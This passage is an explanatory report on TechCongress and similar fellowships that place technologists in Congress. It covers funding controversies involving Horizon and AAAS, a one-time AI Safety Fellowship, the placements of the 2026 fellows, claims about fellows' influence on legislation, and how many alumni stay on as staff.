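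Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. But the programme had begun as Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, whose organisers wrote that they were "particularly excited to support fellows who share OP's focus" on the long-term effects of a few technologies. They wrote this on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and described it as one difference from TechCongress and AAAS, whose programmes they expected theirs to resemble closely.

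Politico also found an August 2022 document that expressed interest in candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's concerns, though it also welcomed other views. Horizon's website no longer had this language by October 2023. The founders did have this preference, but that does not show that later fellows shared it or pressed it on their offices. Heinrich's spokesman said that the senator decided policy and that senior aides supervised his fellow. TechCongress came up only when Zwetsloot and Levine named it and AAAS as other groups that paid for technology fellows.

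Bordelon's second report, on 3 December, was about AAAS. In July, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had dinner with Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS. Mundie warned that the next regular class would not start until September 2024, too late to help with the debate then under way on AI legislation. By October AAAS had placed six AI fellows in the Senate, one with the Banking Committee and the others with Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly.

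Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the money. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon and a small amount from Mundie. Corporate funding was unusual for AAAS, which placed more than 270 fellows across the government that year and relied mostly on federal agencies, science foundations and nonprofits to pay for them. None of the five companies gave to its main programme that year.

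Stretton compared the arrangement to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. Julia MacKenzie, AAAS's chief program officer, replied that the companies could not influence who became a fellow or where the fellows went. Although this answers the charge that companies were choosing congressional staff, it does not fully address Stretton's criticism, because a company can benefit from having more AI experts in Congress without picking them, and Mundie had already proposed the subject and timing and asked his friends at the companies for money.

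### How TechCongress compares

Moore told Bordelon that TechCongress had given up its early ties to technology money, including the seed funding from Reid Hoffman. He said it looked for people with a general interest in technology policy and avoided fellowships on specific technologies. He also argued that technical knowledge made fellows "firmer checks on special interests". Supervisors in the 2018 evaluation had said much the same about meetings with lobbyists.

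The table compares the safeguards that each organisation described in 2023, together with the cap on TechCongress's website.

| | TechCongress | Horizon | AAAS's 2023 AI class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Foundations; no corporate donations | Open Philanthropy at first; its share by late 2023 undisclosed | About 35 percent from five AI companies |
| Subject | Technology in general | Emerging technologies, especially AI and biotechnology | AI |
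| Cap on one funder | 25 percent of budget | None reported | None reported |
| Choice of fellows | No say for funders | Open Philanthropy denied an active role | No say for companies |
| Choice of office | Fellows and offices agree | Horizon denied directing fellows | No say for companies |

TechCongress has the strictest rules on money of the three, but it would still struggle to meet the standard Stretton proposed in October. According to Bordelon, TechCongress fellows were helping Senator John Thune, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee with AI legislation. TechCongress's funders have interests in technology policy too. Kindora lists Knight grants of $800,000 each for the R Street Institute's work on technology policy and the Open Markets Institute's work on competition. Foundations with no commercial stake can still want Congress to act, and no general fellowship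 could keep its fellows away from every subject its donors care about. TechCongress's broad programme and reliance on general support reduce this problem, because no single donor's cause defines the fellows' work.

Congress allows outside organisations to pay fellows. Under Senate Rule 41, a privately paid fellow who works full-time for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. House ethics guidance forbids offices from assigning fellows duties that benefit the sponsoring organisation, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. These rules allowed AAAS to accept company money, so TechCongress is right that its ban on corporate donations goes further than Congress requires.

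Zach Graves, who directed the right-of-center Foundation for American Innovation, objected to corporate branding of fellowships. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two technology fellows whose positions were "presented by" Google and Facebook, which Graves thought was probably legal but almost certainly unethical. He called Congress's reliance on outside fellows "suboptimal", but considered fellowships the least bad option if Congress would not pay for permanent experts. He described TechCongress and AAAS as a valuable stopgap while committees rebuilt their expertise. An aide to Wyden, whose office had one of the AAAS fellows, agreed that larger staff budgets would reduce the need for fellows.

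### The AI Safety Fellowship

In mid-2024, a few months after Moore told Politico that TechCongress avoided fellowships on specific technologies, the organisation announced a one-time AI Safety Fellowship. The fellowship was meant to help federal agencies carry out the long list of AI tasks in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It was TechCongress's first programme in the executive branch.

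Fellows would spend 12 months in an agency, and the Commerce, State, Energy and Homeland Security departments could host them. The stipend was $190,000, nearly twice the annual rate for senior congressional fellows in 2026. TechCongress called the programme a stopgap that would show agencies why they should hire their own experts, and promised that "we will not run this program again". It cited its Digital Service Fellowship as a precedent.

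The work was more technical than most congressional staff work. According to TechCongress's web page for the programme, fellows might study how to audit AI models or test them by simulating attacks, prepare threat assessments, and advise agency leaders and their chief AI officers. They might also help engineers design automated tests of what models can do. TechCongress wanted "several" people with at least seven years of relevant work or graduate study. An independent board would choose them from applications without names, and TechCongress would settle each fellow's agency when it made the offer, rather than leave fellows to find their own hosts.

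Applicants had to pass a federal background check and sign a statement that they had no conflict of interest, including through the financial interests of a partner or dependants. Fellows had to follow the conduct rules for federal employees. TechCongress later renamed the programme the AI Security Fellowship and replaced "safety" with "security" almost throughout its page, but left the tasks and the conflict rules unchanged.

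The fellowship is hard to reconcile with Moore's statement in December 2023 that it was "a red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. Part of the difference is that a congressional office needs someone who can move between subjects, while the agencies needed people with the skills for specific AI tasks. An applicant can also be an AI expert without wanting to push one policy. But Moore had presented the absence of single-technology fellowships as one of TechCongress's protections against conflicts of interest, and the new programme was an exception.

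This makes the source of the money important, but TechCongress's announcement does not name it. The programme's web page includes the question "How is the fellowship funded?", but no answer could be found. The New Venture Fund's $850,000 grant, made in the same year, would more than cover four stipends, but nothing connects it to the fellowship. No record links Open Philanthropy or an AI company to the fellowship either.

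It is also unclear whether anyone took part. TechCongress planned for fellows to start in August or September 2024, and later updated the web page to show that applications had closed. No fellow's name or agency placement could be found, although TechCongress usually publicises both. Its *About Us* page, updated after Thune became majority leader in January 2025, lists three fellowship programmes, including the one-time Digital Service Fellowship but not the AI one. TechCongress may have placed fellows without announcing them, perhaps at an agency's request, but the omission suggests that the programme was very small or never began.

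President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Any fellow who had started on schedule would have been about four or five months into a year of implementing it. There is no public account of whether any fellow finished the year or whether an agency created a permanent post as a result.

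## What fellows and alumni have done, 2019 to 2026

### Where fellows serve

TechCongress had placed about 138 fellows by mid-2026, though published totals vary. It counted 109 in July 2024 and 123 in June 2025. The 15 people placed in 2026 bring the total to 138, which agrees with Khan's "nearly 140" in June 2026. Two other figures fit less well. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) gives 130 for December 2025, although no new class had started since the June count. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) gives 140 for February 2026, when that year's class was still looking for offices.

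TechCongress lists 14 Democratic and 13 Republican senators as past hosts, along with 11 Democratic and four Republican House members. It also lists committees that deal with intelligence, banking, commerce, foreign relations and homeland security. The list counts offices rather than fellows, and it leaves out several recent hosts.

In 2025, seven fellows joined Democrats and seven joined Republicans. In 2026, eight joined Democrats and six joined Republicans. Another went to the House Appropriations Committee, but TechCongress does not say which party's staff she joined.

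| 2026 fellow | Host office | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Merrigan | Sen. Brian Schatz (Democrat) | AI governance, online safety, privacy |
| Evan Straka | Sen. Mark Warner (Democrat) | AI and the future of work, government performance |
| Daniel Reichert | Sen. Ron Wyden (Democrat) | Privacy, cybersecurity, consumer protection |
| Kent Keil | Sen. Mike Rounds (Republican) | AI, data, quantum technology, workforce |
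| Nate Owens | Sen. Eric Schmitt (Republican) | AI for national security |
| Katherine Jin | Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | AI regulation, data centres, automation |
| Indri Adisoemarta | Rep. Doris Matsui (Democrat) | Energy, environment, technology |
| Matthew McMillan | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Consumer protection, privacy |
| Jeremy Yu | Rep. Julie Fedorchak (Republican) | AI and energy, power transmission |
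| Stephen Duraiswamy | Rep. Matt Van Epps (Republican) | Space, cybersecurity, energy |
| Rae Moar | House Oversight, minority staff (Democratic) | Federal technology, including AI |
| Yalini Prabhakaran | House Judiciary, minority staff (Democratic) | AI, intellectual property, antitrust |
| Alexander Koch | House Foreign Affairs, majority staff (Republican) | Export controls, semiconductors |
| Hope Mango | House select committee on China, majority staff (Republican) | AI, semiconductors, robotics |
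| La Chiara Landrum | House Appropriations Committee | Committee modernisation |

Five fellows work for senators, five for representatives and five for House committees. Nine have AI among their listed duties, five of them working for Democrats and four for Republicans. The proportion was similar in 2025, at eight of 14. Their work on AI varies widely. Yu deals with the electricity supply for data centres, while Jin covers automation and the ethics of AI use. Straka's duties include helping to develop AI tools that staff can use for research and tracking information.

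At least four of the 2026 hosts also had a TechCongress fellow in 2025: Rounds, the Republican staffs of the Foreign Affairs Committee and the China select committee, and the Democratic staff of the Judiciary Committee. TechCongress must therefore fairly often make exceptions to its rule against hosting two years in a row, so the rule puts less pressure on offices to hire their own experts than it seems to.

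### The main claims of influence

The best-documented claim concerns the House investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google in 2019 and 2020. Anna Lenhart, a data scientist at IBM, joined the Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee as a fellow in 2020. She told Hendrix (2023), in *An Exit Interview with a Hill Staffer*, that she had expected to work on automated decision systems and found that much of the conduct under investigation depended on them. Amazon's software, for example, could favour the company's own products over those of other sellers. Lenhart studied the markets for cloud computing and web browsers, and read company documents on how the platforms used data from competitors that relied on them.

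TechCongress says its fellows helped draft the subcommittee's report. The printed edition (House Antitrust Subcommittee, 2022) lists Lenhart as "Technologist" among nine staff, five of them lawyers. This confirms that she had a formal role in the investigation but doesn't show which parts of the report she wrote. Lenhart says that Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and other lawyers led the work.

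The subcommittee collected almost 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people. According to Lenhart, the specificity of the questions at the July 2020 hearing surprised the four chief executives. The 2018 evaluation *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* reports that a fellow who had prepared a member for Mark Zuckerberg's testimony that year was disappointed by Congress's weak questioning and blamed a lack of technical staff. The subcommittee did better with a technologist on its team, but it had also spent about a year investigating before the hearing. The main antitrust bills that followed did not pass.

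The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which restricts imports from Xinjiang in China because of forced labour there, became law in December 2021. TechCongress credits its fellows with "driving enactment" of the act but does not name a fellow or describe what anyone did. A bill needs majorities in both chambers, so "driving" is a large claim for someone who works in a single office.

TechCongress also says that its fellows, whom it again does not name, managed the investigation into the allegations of Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who released internal company documents in 2021. The claim is plausible because Haugen testified before the Senate Commerce Committee's consumer protection subcommittee, which is on TechCongress's list of hosts. The disclosures led to hearings but not to a major law on social media. Lenhart told Hendrix that Congress was not ready for the disclosures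 because nobody had yet written the most comprehensive bills on social media transparency.

TechCongress names the fellows involved in two other efforts. B Cavello worked for Senator Ron Wyden in 2021, supporting his office's work on algorithmic accountability. In early 2022, Wyden introduced a new version of his Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required companies to assess the effects of automated decisions. It did not become law, and TechCongress does not say whether Cavello drafted any of the bill.

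Lacey Strahm joined the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2022 under Cathy McMorris Rodgers, its senior Republican, and worked on national data privacy. TechCongress does not name the bill, but it was probably the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, the committee's main privacy bill that year. The bill won almost unanimous support in committee and then stalled, partly because California Democrats opposed it. Lenhart credits committee staff as a group with drafting it.

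In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. TechCongress says its fellows helped organise the hearing. This is its most modest claim, and it is easy to believe because fellows often work on hearings. By October 2023 Blumenthal's office also had a Horizon fellow, so TechCongress was not the only programme supplying him with AI expertise.

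TechCongress also says it contributed to the National Secure Data Service Act, which set up a secure way for federal agencies to share data and became law as part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

### Why a placement does not show authorship

Senior aides supervise fellows and edit their drafts. Members decide which bills to introduce and how to vote, and letters go out under their names. One fellow in the 2018 evaluation defined success as "doing something cool that the boss gets credit for". The memos and drafts that would show who did what rarely become public.

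It is therefore easy to give a fellow too much credit. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released the Great American AI Act, a draft of almost 270 pages on governing the most advanced AI models, according to Transformer. McMillan was Trahan's TechCongress fellow at the time, but his announced subject was consumer privacy. TechCongress says its 2025 fellows supported legislation on generative AI, age verification and cybersecurity, but doesn't name the bills. Its announcement of the 2026 placements also lists subjects, not bills.

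Former fellows give more detail in essays for TechCongress. Joel Burke, a fellow with Representative August Pfluger in 2022, writes that amendments he drafted became law in the annual defence authorisation act. He does not say in the essay which of them, if any, date from his fellowship. Burke later advised Rounds's office on AI and worked on the AI Insight Forums, senators' closed meetings with technology executives and other experts in 2023.

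Crystal Grant, a geneticist, worked on three bills in Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, but none was introduced. She had more success with oversight, which involves holding agencies and companies to account. By her account, her research into the statistical methods of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention led the agency to correct its figures on the risk of death from COVID-19 for people of colour. She also says that her work on racial bias in medical devices led the Food and Drug Administration to act. These results are specific enough to check against the agencies' records, but Grant is the only source for her part in them.

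Lars Erik Schönander worked for the Senate Small Business Committee as a data scientist, and he says Congress has few resources for data science. He searched public sources for risky foreign ties among companies in a federal research grant programme. Senator Joni Ernst raised one of these cases at a hearing, and the committee published a report he had worked on. The link between a fellow's technical skill and the committee's work is unusually clear in this case, though this account also comes from the fellow.

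TechCongress lists "achieving $7 billion for internet accessibility" among the accomplishments of Victoria Houed, who worked for Speaker Nancy Pelosi during the pandemic. Houed says she "got to be in the room when that happened". Many people negotiated the COVID relief legislation that included the money, so her description is probably more accurate.

Some of a fellow's most useful work may not appear in any bill. Lenhart told Hendrix that aides cover too many issues to always check interest groups' arguments, but that she could check those about technology. Moore had wanted this kind of help when he was an aide. If a fellow stops an office from acting on a misleading claim, nobody outside the office is likely to find out.

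### Where alumni go

Chris Soghoian and Sunmin Kim were the first fellows whom congressional offices hired as permanent staff, and Lenhart followed in 2021. She became a senior legislative assistant to Trahan, according to TechCongress' *Politico's Morning Tech*. Trahan had just joined the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Lenhart built her technology portfolio from scratch. The portfolio included the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, a bill on the transparency of online platforms that did not pass. Lenhart left Congress for academic work around the start of 2023 and later became a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Anna Lenhart*.

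Houed also moved to the executive branch. After working at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, she became director of AI policy and strategy in the office of the under secretary for economic affairs. She now works on a way for people to apply for government benefits by text message. Burke went to Mozilla, where he works on AI and privacy policy. Grant studies AI and biological security at the Council on Strategic Risks, a research organisation.

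Connor Sandagata was a data scientist at a political polling firm before his 2025 fellowship with Rounds. He then became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, and covers AI, export controls and permits for data centres. Before hiring him, Lummis had hosted another fellow in 2025, Matt Burtell, who also worked on AI.

Four other members of the 2025 class became staff where they had been fellows:

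- **Ilona Bodnar** advises the Senate Homeland Security Committee on emerging technologies, federal technology purchasing and cybersecurity.
- **Rahul Hebbar** works on export controls and technology standards for the House Foreign Affairs Committee.
- **Joshua Chavez** covers defence technology and trade for Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican.
- **Dhruv Kathuria** covers labour, manufacturing and consumer protection as well as technology for Representative Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat.

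### How many stay

With these five, TechCongress counts 35 fellows who have become congressional staff. That is 27 percent of the 130 placements reported in the same announcement, or 28 percent of the more reliable total of 123. The rate was higher for the 2025 class, at five of 14. The figure of 35 appears to include everyone who ever took such a job, although TechCongress describes them as alumni "serving as staffers". Lenhart had left years earlier, so the number in Congress today must be lower.

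Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of fellows wanted to stay in Congress. If that is true of all classes, fewer than half of those who wanted a job there got one. That would mean Congress mainly lacks posts and salaries rather than willing technologists. TechCongress also says that two-thirds of alumni work in the public sector or in "social impact", but this category is much broader because it includes nonprofits.

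Even the 28 percent does not show how many people work in Congress because of the fellowship, since some might have got there without it. The Harvard People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* uses a better test, comparing the careers of fellows and finalists among more than 2,000 applicants to four public service fellowships. In the year after the programme, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job. The gap then narrowed but was still significant eight years after the fellowship began.

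TechCongress was not one of the four programmes. One of the four, the Presidential Management Fellows Program, hires its fellows as federal employees from the start, so they can stay more easily than fellows whose outside stipends run out. But TechCongress interviews finalists every year, so it could make the same comparison.

The low share of fellows who stay is a serious weakness in a programme meant to build expertise, because each new fellow has to learn how Congress works from the start. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that such fellowships are broadly positive, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asked why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Moore made a similar point to Roll Call in 2026, saying "That expertise needs to live in-house."

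The alumni record partly answers the objection. Lenhart spent three years in Congress rather than one, and Sandagata took what he had learned with Rounds to a second senator working on AI. Former fellows in agencies and nonprofits still use what they learned, but their knowledge is no longer available to an aide who needs an answer before a vote.

A staff job is not secure either. Aides in a personal office depend on one member, and the party in power hires most committee staff. Democrats are due to take control of the House in January 2027, and Republican committee staffs will then shrink. Hebbar and others on those staffs could lose their jobs, however useful they have been.

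### Moves towards permanent staff in 2026

In October 2026 Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced he was hiring someone to work only on AI in the next Congress, which runs from January 2027 to January 2029. In *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is...*, Irwin (2026) found no other House member who had directly recruited personal staff for AI alone. In other offices, an aide covers AI as one of several subjects. Moran's recruit will work alongside such an aide.

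Moran had introduced a bill in June that would require leading AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. He does not sit on the committees that handle most major AI legislation and employ experts on it, so the new post gives him his own adviser. Moran calls the post a fellowship, so it may be temporary.

Lenhart wants Congress to rebuild the committee staffs that it cut in the 1990s. In November 2026 she criticised Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat expected to become Speaker, for leaving this out of his priorities. She argues that without enough experts, committees hold shallow investigations that consist of a letter, a press release and a hearing made for social media, and lobbyists influence or even write many bills. Grant's experience suggests that a well-researched letter can still change what an agency does, but one fellow cannot review a million documents.

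A bipartisan bill would go further and bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). Lenhart's examples of what committee staff can achieve are the antitrust investigation and the 2022 privacy bill. Both were substantial work, but Congress passed neither the main antitrust bills nor the privacy bill. She told Hendrix in 2023 that a technology bill also needs 60 votes in the Senate, support from party leaders and the president, and usually a crisis that forces Congress to act.
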